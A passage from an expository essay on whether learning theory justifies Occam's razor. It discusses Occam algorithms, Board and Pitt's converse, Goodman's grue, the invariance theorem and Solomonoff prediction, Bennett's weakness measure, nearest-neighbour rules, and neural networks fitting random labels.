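Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that the 1987 theorem doesn't justify Occam's razor as a guide to truth, but they reject the "Anti-Occam" algorithm, partly because a longest hypothesis may not exist. Length is a property of descriptions, and a language may allow infinitely many descriptions of the same hypothesis. For example, one can keep adding the clause "and bit 3 is either on or off" without changing any label. Counting only the shortest description of each hypothesis would remove the duplicates, but finding that description is NP-hard for some classes. Even then, there would be no longest hypothesis in the 1987 paper's setting, where one hypothesis can cover strings of every length.

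Shalizi recommends both papers but doubts that this objection is fair. Shalizi thinks "Anti-Occam" algorithms are well defined once we fix a way of representing hypotheses, and that the original Occam algorithms depend on the representation too. The conjunctions above support this view, because there are longest conjunctions if each one can be written in only one way.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that Occam algorithms depend on the representation, but they don't regard this as a defect, because learnability depends on the representation too. An example is the class of rules of the form "yes when A or B or C holds", where A, B and C are each conjunctions. Finding a rule of this form that fits a sample is NP-hard. But every such rule can also be written as a single conjunction of clauses, each of which joins one condition from A, one from B and one from C with "or". The method of deleting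 violated conditions works on these clauses just as it did on single conditions, and quickly finds a hypothesis that fits.

Their more important objection concerns whether the class contains the true rule. By definition, an Occam algorithm's hypotheses have a maximum length, which is never less than the length of the true rule. The true rule is therefore always among the candidates, without any assumption about similarity.

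The learner doesn't need to know the length of the true rule. It can try every one-bit description, then every two-bit description, and so on, stopping at the first hypothesis that fits. If the true rule takes 32 bits, the search ends at 32 bits or sooner, after fewer than 8.6 billion candidates. Testing that many would often take too long in practice, but the number is small enough for the counting bound to be useful. The learner couldn't search from longest to shortest unless descriptions had a maximum length.

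Keinath-Esmail and Louis also try to repair the "Anti-Occam" algorithm by telling the learner a minimum length for the true rule and admitting every hypothesis longer than that. The class now contains the truth but is far too large. On the 20-bit domain, excluding everything shorter than 32 bits removes at most about 4 billion of the 2^1,048,576 hypotheses, and the bound for 1,000 observations remains about 72,700%. For strings of n bits, the logarithm of the number of hypotheses grows roughly as 2^n, so no number of observations polynomial in n is enough.

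A small class of long hypotheses can work if the learner has the right knowledge. In another of their examples, the learner knows that the true rule's serial number comes from a sparse sequence built out of rare primes, and can learn the rule efficiently by searching only that sequence. Without such knowledge, the learner would have no reason to choose that class over countless others of the same size.

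They conclude that starting with short rules is a practical way to search when one knows little about the truth. Length has a natural minimum, and raising the length limit eventually brings in any rule the language can express. They add that any other discrete quantity with a minimum would work in principle.

One of Shalizi's examples shows that that last claim needs a qualification. Shalizi asks why choosing the simplest theory that fits should lead to the truth better than choosing the one whose statement contains the fewest e's. The number of e's is discrete and never falls below zero, but infinitely many statements contain none, so a learner who had to try those first would never reach the others. A usable ordering must also, like Sally's ranking of bus timetables, place only finitely many hypotheses ahead of any given one, and few enough at the early levels for the bound to be useful.

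Ordering candidates by length meets this condition, but so do many other orderings. Keinath-Esmail and Louis have a good argument for starting with few candidates and adding more, but it doesn't show that the short ones should come first. They don't claim it does, and they deny that simplicity makes a hypothesis more likely to be true.

### From learning back to short hypotheses

Herrmann also complains that the 1987 theorem proves only the less interesting direction of the implication, that a class with an Occam algorithm is learnable. A philosopher would want to know whether every learnable class must have an Occam algorithm. Board and Pitt (1992) prove this converse for many natural classes in *On the necessity of Occam algorithms*, a result they first presented in 1990.

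Their condition is that the class is *closed under exception lists*, meaning that one can take any hypothesis in the class, reverse its labels on a finite list of cases, and efficiently write the result as another hypothesis in the class. Programs have this property because a program can check a short table before applying its general rule. Decision trees, logical circuits and finite automata also have it. Conjunctions do not, since "bit 3 on and bit 7 off, except for this one string" is not a conjunction.

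The proof takes any efficient learning algorithm for such a class and turns it into an Occam algorithm:

1. Treat the sample of m observations as if it were the whole source. Whenever the learning algorithm asks for a new case, pick one of the m observations at random.
2. Ask the algorithm for a true error of at most ε. Since the source is now the sample, its hypothesis will, with high probability, mislabel at most εm of the observations.
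3. List those mistakes and patch the hypothesis with the list, so that it fits the whole sample.

The patched hypothesis combines the learning algorithm's rule with a lookup table of the rule's mistakes. To count as the output of an Occam algorithm, it must grow more slowly than the sample. A smaller ε keeps the table short but allows a longer rule, because the algorithm has more work to do. The rule can't be longer than the running time allows, and an efficient algorithm's running time grows no faster than some power of 1/ε.

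Suppose the running time grows as (1/ε)^3, and set ε to m^(−1/4). With 10,000 observations, ε is 10%, so the list has at most 1,000 exceptions, and the limit on the rule's length is proportional to 10^3, also 1,000. With 100 million observations, ε is 1%, and both figures rise to a million. The sample grows 10,000-fold, but the limits on the rule and the list grow only 1,000-fold. In general, if the running time grows as (1/ε)^k and ε is set to m^(−1/(k+1)), both limits grow as m^(k/(k+1)), where the exponent is always below 1.

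In Board and Pitt's version, the algorithm had to receive the size of the true rule and the permitted probability of failure δ as inputs, and the limit on its output's complexity could increase as δ shrank. The definition that Blumer and colleagues used allows neither, but Keinath-Esmail proves the converse for that definition too. The modified algorithm chooses a number y according to how much running time the sample size allows, and uses y in place of the true rule's size and 1/y in place of δ. Larger samples allow a larger y, which eventually covers the values needed. Keinath-Esmail also shows that if a few mistakes on the sample are acceptable, the patch is unnecessary, because every efficient PAC learning algorithm is then already an approximate Occam algorithm.

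Board and Pitt interpret their result as showing that, for many classes, learning is equivalent to data compression. The mathematical connection is strong, but it offers little support for preferring simplicity. Their construction starts with an algorithm that can already learn, and makes its hypothesis longer by adding exceptions for the observed cases it gets wrong. On a large domain, correcting these few cases hardly changes the true error. The hypothesis is short compared with the sample because the algorithm had limited time to write it, whether or not the algorithm favoured short hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis likewise find no inherent advantage in using an Occam algorithm over another learning algorithm for the same class.

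### Small classes and simple truths

Part of the remaining disagreement is about whether a small class counts as simple. Sterkenburg applies "simple" to classes, so the 801 longest conjunctions form a simple class even though each member is complex. Grünwald, in *Lucky Ockham*, also assigns complexity to the class and not to its members. On this usage, Herrmann's theorem supports a preference for simplicity as much as the original theorem does.

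Grünwald adds that this kind of complexity isn't arbitrary. Suppose each coefficient of a curve can take 1,024 values, which gives about a million straight lines and a billion quadratic curves. A code could give the lines longer codewords than the quadratics, with 32 bits for each line and 31 for each quadratic, but it would waste nearly half the available codewords. Another code could shorten every line's codeword to 21 bits without lengthening any quadratic's. The counting therefore gives a reason to prefer the smaller collection, though it still doesn't justify ranking one particular line above one particular quadratic.

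Sterkenburg's guarantees also do not require the class to contain a perfect hypothesis, an assumption he considers very strong. With the 801 longest conjunctions, the learner could tell from a high sample error that the class is poor, but would still have to decide which class to try next.

All the parties accept the 1987 theorem and agree that its bound depends on the number of candidates. Shalizi, Herrmann, and Keinath-Esmail and Louis also agree that the theorem does not show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Shalizi and Kelly add that predicting well and finding the truth can require different choices. The parties disagree about whether starting with short hypotheses has an advantage over starting with another small class.

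To show that simplicity itself helps, we would need a theorem that ordering hypotheses by length requires fewer observations than rival orderings across some realistic range of problems. Another proof that small classes generalise would not be enough, because it would apply equally to short and long hypotheses. The no-free-lunch results rule out an advantage for any ordering on average over all labellings, so the choice of range would need an independent justification.

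Experiments could help to show whether simplicity matters apart from the small number of candidates. Researchers could fix a description language and draw up two lists with the same number of hypotheses, one containing the shortest and the other containing longer ones chosen at random. They could then try both lists on many real problems. The counting argument gives both lists the same bound, so if the short list contained good hypotheses far more often, the difference would have to come from the problems. Keinath-Esmail and Louis expect real data to favour short descriptions because their structure often makes them compressible. For them, the open question is why the data that people care about are so simple.

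## Whether the ranking depends on the language of description

An experiment that compares hypotheses by length has to measure them in some language, and a hypothesis that is short in one language may be long in another. The philosopher Nelson Goodman published the best-known example in a 1954 chapter called *The New Riddle of Induction*.

### Green and grue

Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain time T, and blue otherwise. If T is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the same observations, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after T.

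Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words a speaker already has, so the mention of T in the definition of "grue" does not show that "grue" is artificial. Let "bleen" mean blue if first examined before T, and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if first examined before T, and bleen otherwise", so for them the definition of "green" mentions a time. Broadview Press' *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (2011), a supplement to a philosophy textbook, concludes that which word looks illegitimate "depends on where you start".

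Suppose a basic colour word takes 5 bits in either language and the clause about T takes 25. In English, "green" takes 5 bits and "grue" takes 35, because its definition needs two colour words and the clause. In the other language, the sizes are reversed. With a prior of 2^(−size), the English speaker starts with odds of about a billion to one in favour of green emeralds, and the other speaker starts with the same odds in favour of grue ones. Emeralds examined before T don't change either set of odds, because both hypotheses predict them equally well.

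Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is the better word to predict with. This fits his general view that a rule of inference is justified if it agrees with the inferences people accept, and that an inference is justified if it agrees with the rules. He admitted that this is circular, but thought the circle was virtuous.

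A community that had always predicted with "grue" would have a word as entrenched as our "green" and an equally good record up to T. Under Goodman's rule, its members should expect emeralds to be blue after T. Goodman might have accepted this, since he thought that telling true predictions from false ones in advance would require foreknowledge. But anyone who recommends Occam's razor as a guide to prediction needs more than a description of existing habits.

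The main alternative, which the philosopher David Lewis developed in the 1980s, is that some properties are *natural*. Green things really resemble one another, while a grue thing from before T and one from after it do not. We should therefore measure simplicity in a language whose basic words stand for natural properties. It is difficult, though, to find out which properties are natural. If we look for them in our best scientific theories, and we chose those theories partly for their simplicity, we have already relied on the language we were trying to justify.

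Neth (2025), in *Random Emeralds*, argues that random sampling gives a reason to doubt the grue hypothesis before seeing any emeralds. The argument assumes that whether an emerald is green doesn't depend on when someone examines it. Suppose there are a million emeralds and people examine 1,000 of them, picked at random, before T. For all emeralds to be grue, those 1,000 must be green and all the others blue. If exactly 1,000 are green, the chance of picking just those at random is less than one in 10^3,432.

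A speaker of the other language could make the same argument for "grue" by assuming that being grue doesn't depend on when a thing is examined. The assumption about green is much more plausible, but we know that from studying minerals and light. Norton would call it a background fact, and it has nothing to do with the length of a description.

### A one-bit name for any hypothesis

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a mathematical example of the same symmetry. It uses arithmetic modulo 19, in which only the remainder after division by 19 counts. An unknown function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The functions x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 both fit, but for the input 0, the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 9.

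The first function belongs to the class of straight lines, ax + b, which has 361 members. The second belongs to the class of functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which also has 361 members and so gets the same bound. The second class was tailored to the data, as its form suggests, but we can't tell this from its size. If we recorded each output y as y − x³ + 4x², the second function would become a straight line and the first a cubic.

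A change of code can favour any hypothesis, such as one particular lookup table. If a language's descriptions need no separators, a new language can describe the table with the single bit 0 and every other hypothesis with a 1 followed by its old description. The old descriptions used at most the whole supply of codewords that the Kraft–McMillan inequality allows. With an extra bit each, they use at most half, which leaves the other half for the table. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity in this way, since some code gives each hypothesis about log2(1/prior) bits.

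The error bounds remain valid if the new language is fixed before the sample is drawn. If the table then fits all 1,000 observations, Langford's bound on its true error is about 0.4%. The bound for the two-condition conjunction rises only from 2.5% to 2.6%. But a table picked in advance with a true error of 25% has less than one chance in 10^124 of fitting the sample, so the learner will almost certainly never apply the bound to it.

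If someone waits for the sample and then gives the one-bit name to the table that memorises it, that table is sure to fit. The formula still gives 0.4%, but the true error is about 25%. The proof fails because it adds up the allowed failure probabilities of all the hypotheses in one fixed language. Here each sample would have led to a different language, in which a different table received half of the allowance δ. With 2^21,000 possible tables, these halves add up to 2^20,999 times δ. A valid description has to distinguish the table from every other table the learner might have named, which again takes 21,000 bits.

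### The invariance theorem

Defenders of description length reply that switching between general-purpose languages can change sizes only by a limited amount. Let K_A(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of its shortest program, in a language A. The invariance theorem is that for any two universal languages A and B, which can both express every program, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

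K_A(x) and K_B(x) differ by at most c.

The proof starts with the shortest program for x in language B. Since A is universal, there is a translator written in A that can read and run any program in B. The translator followed by the B program is a program for x in A, so K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) plus the length of the translator. The same argument works with the languages exchanged, and c is the length of the longer translator. This length doesn't depend on x, because the same translator works for every program.

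The one-bit name for the lookup table is consistent with the theorem, because a translator from the new language has to specify what the bit 0 stands for. The translator must therefore contain the table, which takes about 3,400 bits even when compressed.

Suppose the translators between two languages each take 100 bits. The description of one hypothesis may then be up to 100 bits longer in the second language, and that of another up to 100 bits shorter, so the gap between their lengths can change by at most 200 bits. In this table, a negative gap means the order is reversed.

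| Shorter and longer hypothesis in the first language | Gap in the first language | Possible gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction; compressed lookup table | 3,368 bits | 3,168 to 3,568 bits |
| "Green"; "grue" | 30 bits | −170 to 230 bits |
| Conjunction; same conjunction with one exception | 20 bits | −180 to 220 bits |

The conjunction ranks far ahead of the lookup table in both languages. The rankings of the other two pairs may differ, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either language.

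Vitányi and Li describe the shortest description length as "asymptotically unique and objective". Sterkenburg answers that this depends on whether we fix the languages or the sequence first. If we fix two languages and then look at longer and longer sequences, the difference between their shortest description lengths, per bit of sequence, shrinks to zero. But if we start with one particular sequence, as a learner with a given sample does, we can choose languages that make the difference as large as we like.

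Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept that for any continuation of a short sequence, one can choose a universal machine that predicts it. They propose putting everything the learner already knows before the sequence, in the extreme case all of scientific knowledge. The sequence is then never short, so they expect the choice of machine to have little effect. Sterkenburg notes that the theorem doesn't guarantee this, since for any two versions of Solomonoff's predictor there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

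### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2023), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two standard defences of Solomonoff's prior conflict. Critics object that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine, and defenders answer that the different versions converge with more data. Critics also object that nobody can compute the prior, and defenders answer that computable approximations exist. But the approximations do not always converge, so people who can use only approximations can't rely on the convergence defence.

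Putnam's construction shows how two predictors can keep disagreeing however much of the same data they see. For any computable predictor, it gives a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. A second predictor, based on a machine on which that sequence has a short program, could soon predict it almost perfectly.

One could try to allow only "natural" machines and exclude those that Neth, following Goodman, calls "gruesome". That requires a criterion for natural machines, which seems no easier to find than a criterion for natural properties.

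### Length relative to what the learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues measure a program's length relative to all the information a person already has, instead of looking for a single correct language. Formally, the program runs on a fixed universal computer with a second input, called an *oracle*, that holds this information.

Ebtekar and colleagues use the text of *Hamlet* to illustrate how the length of a description depends on what the recipient already has. Someone with no relevant information needs the full text. Someone with a decompression program needs only the compressed file, someone with an Internet connection needs a one-line command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only its title. On this measure, a lookup table has a one-bit name only for a learner who already has the table. Storing every possible table beforehand wouldn't help, because the learner would still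 need to specify which one to use. Ebtekar and colleagues note that in Jorge Luis Borges's imagined library of all possible 410-page books, directions to a particular book would be as complex as its text.

The main theorem compares Solomonoff's method, with access to the oracle, to any rival predictor. Up to a constant, the method's total logarithmic loss exceeds the rival's by at most the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the oracle lacks. To do better by 500 bits, a rival must therefore contain roughly 500 bits of such information, which provably no short program can create. The earlier bound used the rival's whole length. If the rival's code includes a million random bits, that bound is above a million, but the new bound can still be small because random bits contain almost no information about the data.

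The theorem guarantees only that the learner does nearly as well as any method available to it, and all of those methods may predict badly. The constant still depends on the fixed computer, but it can be smaller than before because a program can get an interpreter from the oracle instead of containing one.

The proposal also resembles entrenchment, because a community with centuries of records about grue emeralds would have short programs for "grue", and the theorem would apply to its members too. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that accessibility varies with the learner. Their measure is less arbitrary than a free choice of language, because learners don't choose what they already know, but two well-informed learners can still rank the same hypotheses differently.

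### Removing the format from the Occam theorem

A wasteful format can make a hypothesis look complicated. Li and colleagues avoid this in their version of the Occam theorem by measuring a hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that produces it when given the true rule. The learner doesn't need to know the true rule, which appears only in the proof. If a program of at most k bits can always turn the true rule into the learning method's output, the method has at most about 2^k possible outputs, and the counting argument applies to those.

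Li and colleagues apply their version of the theorem to the sequencing of human DNA. The true sequence is a string of three billion letters, and each observation is a fragment of about 500. Laboratories repeatedly merge the two fragments that overlap most, until one string contains them all. Researchers conjecture that this string is never more than twice as long as the shortest one that contains every fragment. In the ordinary theorem, every letter of the result counts towards the length of its description. But someone who had the true string could describe the result much more briefly, by dividing it into stretches of overlapping fragments and specifying where the first and last fragment of each stretch belong and how they join. That takes about 71 bits for each stretch. Li and colleagues calculate that, with this shorter description, the theorem requires only about a seventh as many fragments.

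They call their measure "absolute and objective" because universal machines can simulate one another, but the choice of machine can still change its value by up to the constant from the invariance theorem. A learner also cannot use the measure to rank hypotheses, because it depends on the true rule, which the learner does not know. If the true rule were an enormous table, a near copy of that table would count as simple.

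### Counting guesses

In *The Relationship Between Occam's Razor and Convergent Guessing*, Wolpert (1990) considers only what hypotheses predict, not how they are written. An *architecture* is a kind of system together with all its possible settings, such as a neural network with all the values its weights could take. By Wolpert's measure, the simplest answer for a new case is the one given most often by the architecture's settings that fit the sample.

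*Convergent guessing* means that the average guess gets closer to the correct answer as observations accumulate. Wolpert argues that convergent guessing implies Occam's razor in this sense for large enough samples, roughly because the most common guess should approach the correct answer if the average does. Wolpert says that whether guesses converge depends on the kinds of problem likely to arise in our universe.

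The measure does not use length, but it still depends on the architecture. Suppose 000 has the label "no", 111 has the label "yes", and the new case is 110. Wolpert requires that an architecture can reproduce every possible sample, so that nobody can build the data into the method. An architecture that includes all conjunctions on three bits and all 256 complete tables meets this requirement.

Seven conjunctions fit the sample, one for each way of requiring some or all of the bits to be on. Four of them give "no" for 110 and three give "yes". The 64 tables that fit divide evenly, so the combined count is 36 to 35 in favour of "no". If rules that join their conditions with "or" replace the conjunctions, seven again fit, but six of them give "yes", so the combined count becomes 38 to 33 in favour of "yes".

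### Bennett's weakness

In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) recommends the weakest hypothesis that fits, meaning the one that permits the most. Bennett starts with a finite *vocabulary* of basic facts. A *statement* is a set of these facts that can all hold together, and its *weakness* is the number of statements that contain it. "All things are blue crabs" is short but not weak, because it excludes almost everything.

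In one of Bennett's examples, a language has six statements and two hypotheses fit the task. One hypothesis is a single fact that occurs in two of the statements. The other is longer, since it consists of two facts, but it is weaker because those facts occur together in four of the statements.

A hypothesis that permits only the memorised cases comes last in this ranking. In the 20-bit example, it permits 1,000 combinations of a string and a label, while the true conjunction permits 1,048,576. But a lookup table with a default answer also permits 1,048,576, because it gives every string one label. The table and the conjunction are therefore equally weak, unless the vocabulary happens to make one of them weaker.

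Bennett proves that choosing the weakest hypothesis gives the best chance of success on a larger task that includes the known one, and that choosing the shortest does not. The proof assumes that all tasks expressible in the vocabulary are equally likely. Suppose n statements lie outside the known task and a hypothesis permits k of them. Bennett counts 2^n ways the larger task could continue, and the hypothesis succeeds in 2^k of these. Its chance of success is therefore 2^(k − n), which doubles with each additional statement it permits.

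This result is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, which also averages over all possibilities but finds no advantage for any ranking, because the two concern different tasks. Bennett's tasks can accept several answers in the same situation, so a permissive hypothesis suits more of them. In the no-free-lunch setting, each case has one correct label and each hypothesis gives one label, so all hypotheses permit the same number of combinations of case and label.

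Bennett also compared the two rules on binary addition and multiplication. Each task had 16 eight-bit strings, with four bits of input followed by four of output. A program took some of the strings and found the weakest and the shortest hypotheses that fitted them, in a vocabulary based on propositional logic. It then used each hypothesis to fill in a bit missing from all 16 strings. The table gives the share of trials in which the hypothesis produced exactly the right 16 strings.

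| Strings seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

Bennett reports that the weakest hypotheses succeeded 1.1 to 5 times as often as the shortest. The factor of 5 comes from success rates of 5% and 1% in at most 256 trials, so it is very uncertain. The results for 14 strings are more convincing, with margins of error of about 10 percentage points for addition and 5 or 6 for multiplication.

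Weakness also did better on a second measure, the average share of the correct strings that a hypothesis produced, by 75% to 48% after six additions. But this measure doesn't penalise wrong strings, so it gives an advantage to hypotheses that permit more strings. The experiments used only one kind of language and a domain of 16 inputs, so they can't rule out that the shortest hypotheses in some other language would have done better.

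*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) proves that if any fact can be a basic term, every behaviour has a description one term long, so length can't distinguish between behaviours. Bennett argues that simplicity seems to work because real vocabularies are limited. A process that favours versatility, such as natural selection, would tend to give short forms to weak constraints because they are useful in many situations. Simple hypotheses would then generalise well because they tend to be weak, and simplicity itself would have no effect.

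Weakness also depends on the vocabulary, because it is a count of statements. If the newcomer's language had a hundred words for shades of orange and only one for green, a hypothesis that permits any orange papaya would be much weaker, even though the fruit would be the same.

### When the choice of language matters

With Langford's bound, a 100-bit difference in size changes the limit on true error by 100 × ln 2 / m, where m is the number of observations. That is 69 percentage points for 100 observations, 6.9 for 1,000 and 0.07 for 100,000. In a medical study with 200 patients, the choice between two reasonable languages could therefore decide whether a rule has a useful guarantee. With millions of independent observations, the choice would hardly matter unless someone had built a large table into one of the languages.

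A larger sample doesn't help to choose between "green" and "grue", because every observation comes from before T. The bounds hold for both hypotheses, since they cover only new cases from the same source. The two hypotheses always agree on those cases and disagree only about emeralds that this source never produces. When hypotheses differ only about conditions unlike any in the sample, even a million observations don't change the relative odds set by the choice of language. The learner then needs other knowledge, such as whether anything could make emeralds change colour at T.

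## Whether a hypothesis that memorises its data can predict well

A lookup table predicts badly in any description language because of the default answer it gives to cases it has not stored. Another method could store the same observations, fit them just as perfectly and answer the unseen cases better.

### Copying the nearest stored case

The *nearest-neighbour rule* stores the whole sample and gives each new case the label of the closest stored case. If no case appears twice with different labels, the rule is consistent with the sample, because each stored case is its own nearest neighbour.

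In the earlier example of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the label "yes" above 0.75, the lookup table's true error stayed at 25% however many numbers it stored. The nearest-neighbour rule can mislabel a number only if it falls between the two stored numbers closest to 0.75 on either side. With 1,000 observations, its expected true error is about 0.05%, and doubling the sample halves that error.

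Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that the nearest-neighbour rule also works with noisy labels. If R is the lowest true error of any hypothesis, the rule's expected true error approaches a limit of at most 2R(1 − R) as the sample grows, which is never more than twice R. Suppose cases of a certain kind have the label "yes" 90% of the time. Always answering "yes" for them is best, and is wrong 10% of the time. In a very large sample, the nearest stored case is so similar to the new one that its label is also "yes" with a probability of about 90%. The rule is wrong when the two labels differ, which has a probability of about 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.

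The argument assumes that cases close together have nearly the same probability of being labelled "yes". As Chaudhuri and Dasgupta explain in *Rates of convergence for nearest neighbor classification*, Cover and Hart required this probability to vary continuously with distance, except at cases that are likely enough to recur exactly. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, showed that the limit holds without this condition for points in ordinary space. The limit does not give the error for any particular sample size, but Chaudhuri and Dasgupta prove bounds for finite samples. These bounds depend on how quickly the probability of "yes" changes from a case to its nearest neighbours.

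The 20-bit strings show how much the choice of distance matters. Suppose the distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ. With 1,000 stored strings, the nearest one to a new string typically differs from it in three bits. There is a 28% chance that bit 3 or bit 7 is among those three, and in half of those cases the label changes. Averaged over all distances to the nearest string, the rule's true error is about 14%, which is better than the table's 25% but far worse than the conjunction's zero. The rule does worse than the conjunction because this distance gives the 18 irrelevant bits as much weight as the two that matter.

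If the correct label is instead "yes" when an odd number of bits are on, the nearest-neighbour rule has a true error of about 56%, worse than tossing a coin. Changing one bit reverses this label, so a neighbour three bits away has the opposite label. Like any other method, the nearest-neighbour rule has an inductive bias, which is the assumption that similar cases have similar labels.

### Layers of small tables

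Chatterjee (2018), in *Learning and Memorization*, tested whether memorising can work without any measure of distance. The test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for learning and 10,000 for testing. The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with each of an image's 784 pixels reduced to black or white. A single lookup table for all the pixels would need 2^784 rows, nearly all of them empty, so its answers to new images would be guesses.

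Chatterjee replaced it with five layers of 1,024 small tables and a final table that gives the overall output. In the first version, each table takes only eight bits as input. For tables in the first layer, these are eight randomly picked pixels, and for later tables, they are the outputs of eight randomly picked tables in the layer before. Each table has one row for each of the 256 possible patterns. For each pattern, the method counts how many of the sample's images were labelled "yes" and how many "no", and the table outputs the majority label. Ties and empty rows get a random output that stays fixed. The method fills in the tables one layer at a time, with no search and no later adjustment.

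Tables in the first layer are right about 61% of the time on the sample, and those in the fifth about 88%. The whole network labels 87% of the new images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The next table shows the results for other table sizes, and for when Chatterjee shuffled the sample's labels at random.

| Bits read by each table | Correct on the sample | Correct on new images | Correct on the sample, shuffled labels |
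|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 66% | 51% |
| 8 | 89% | 87% | 60% |
| 12 | 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 14 | 100% | 83% | 92% |
| 16 | 100% | 66% | 98% |

A table that reads eight bits has an average of 234 images in each row, so its answers are based on many observations. A table that reads 16 bits has 65,536 rows, more than there are images, and behaves much more like the single giant table. But the version with 14 bits fits the sample almost perfectly and still labels 83% of new images correctly.

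On the same task, the nearest-neighbour rule got 97% and a standard neural network for images got 98%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the task was to separate five kinds of object from five others. The small tables and the nearest-neighbour rule both got 63%, and the neural network got 71%. The nearest-neighbour rule no longer beat the tables because counting the pixels that differ is a good measure of similarity for digits but a poor one for photographs.

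In another of Chatterjee's experiments, each 20-bit string encoded the position of a point in a square, and the label depended on whether the point was inside a circle. Networks whose tables each read ten bits memorised the sample perfectly but did not learn the circle, while those whose tables each read two bits labelled the held-back points almost perfectly.

The counting argument explains little of this. For the digits, it limits the gap between sample error and true error to 34 percentage points when each table reads two bits. The limit doubles with every two extra bits, so from six bits on it exceeds 100 points and is useless. Chatterjee adds that some networks of small tables do not generalise even with two bits each, and does not settle why these networks do.

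### Networks that fit random labels

Chatterjee was responding to an experiment on neural networks that had troubled researchers two years earlier. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the weights on the connections between them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks once on the true labels and once on labels assigned at random. They used CIFAR-10 with all ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

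They also switched the usual forms of regularisation on and off. *Weight decay* penalises large weights, *dropout* disables random units during training, and a third form adds altered copies of the photographs, such as random crops.

| Data | Labels | Regularisation | Correct on the sample | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | true | crops, weight decay | 100% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | true | none | 100% | 86% |
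| CIFAR-10 | random | none | 100% | 10% |
| ImageNet | true | altered copies, weight decay, dropout | 92% | 78% |
| ImageNet | true | none | 99.5% | 60% |
| ImageNet | random | weight decay, dropout | 91% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | random | none | 95% | 0.1% |

Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the networks did no better than guessing on new images. Yet they fitted the random labels almost as well as the true ones, and training took only slightly longer.

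The capacity of the hypothesis class, which the VC dimension measures, cannot explain why a hypothesis that memorises its data predicts well. A guarantee based on capacity alone has to hold for every source of data, including one that labels photographs at random. With random labels on CIFAR-10, the gap between accuracy on the sample and on new images was 90 percentage points, so no such guarantee for this class and sample size could limit the gap to much less than 90 points. With the true labels and no regularisation, the gap was only 14 points.

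Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the experiment also rules out the possibility that training reaches only a small and simple part of the class. If training were limited in this way, the network would have failed to fit the random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n cases with d features each. The network first reduces each case to a single number, which gives the cases an order. Each case has its own unit, which switches on just below that case's number and so has no effect on lower cases. The units' weights can therefore be set one at a time, from the lowest case up, to make each case's output correct without changing the earlier ones. The resulting network is a lookup table. It would need about 102,000 weights for the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10,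 and the network in the experiment had 1.6 million.

Regularisation is a better candidate explanation for good prediction, since switching it off on ImageNet lowered test accuracy by 18 percentage points, to 60%. But 60% is 600 times the accuracy of random guessing, and weight decay and dropout together did not stop the same network from fitting random labels, though weight decay did stop one of the smaller networks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularisation helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good prediction.

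None of this contradicts the theorems, because a complex hypothesis class without a uniform guarantee may still predict well on the sources that people care about. But the experiment rules out the classical explanation of why these networks predict well.

### What a perfect fit conceals

Real labels contain errors, and a hypothesis that fits them all has fitted the errors too. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that its sample error is therefore misleading. Suppose that even the best possible hypothesis mislabels a share q of new cases, because that share of the labels is unpredictable. A hypothesis that fits the sample perfectly has a sample error of zero but a true error of at least q. This gap remains however large the sample grows, so no theorem can show that the two errors converge.

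Suppose each label in the 20-bit example has a 10% chance of being wrong. A sample of 1,000 then contains about 100 wrong labels.

| Hypothesis | Sample error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| True conjunction | about 10% | 10% |
| True conjunction with a list of exceptions | 0% | 10.01% |
| Lookup table, default "no" | 0% | 30% |

The second hypothesis has a list of exceptions added to it, like those in Board and Pitt's construction. The domain is so large that memorising every error in the sample barely changes the hypothesis's predictions. It has the same sample error as the lookup table, but the lookup table's true error is three times as high.

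Something similar may happen in large networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe how the statistician Peter Bartlett and co-workers, in 2021, split a perfectly fitting function into the sum of two parts. One part is simple, such as a smooth function, and does the predicting. The other is "spiky" and makes the sum pass through every observation without disturbing the predictions elsewhere. Bartlett's group analysed this in detail for linear regression with very many features and for a simplified kind of two-layer network, so it is a conjecture that the same happens in other networks. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this idea. When they randomised a growing share of CIFAR-10's labels, the networks still fitted the whole sample, and their results on new images worsened only gradually.

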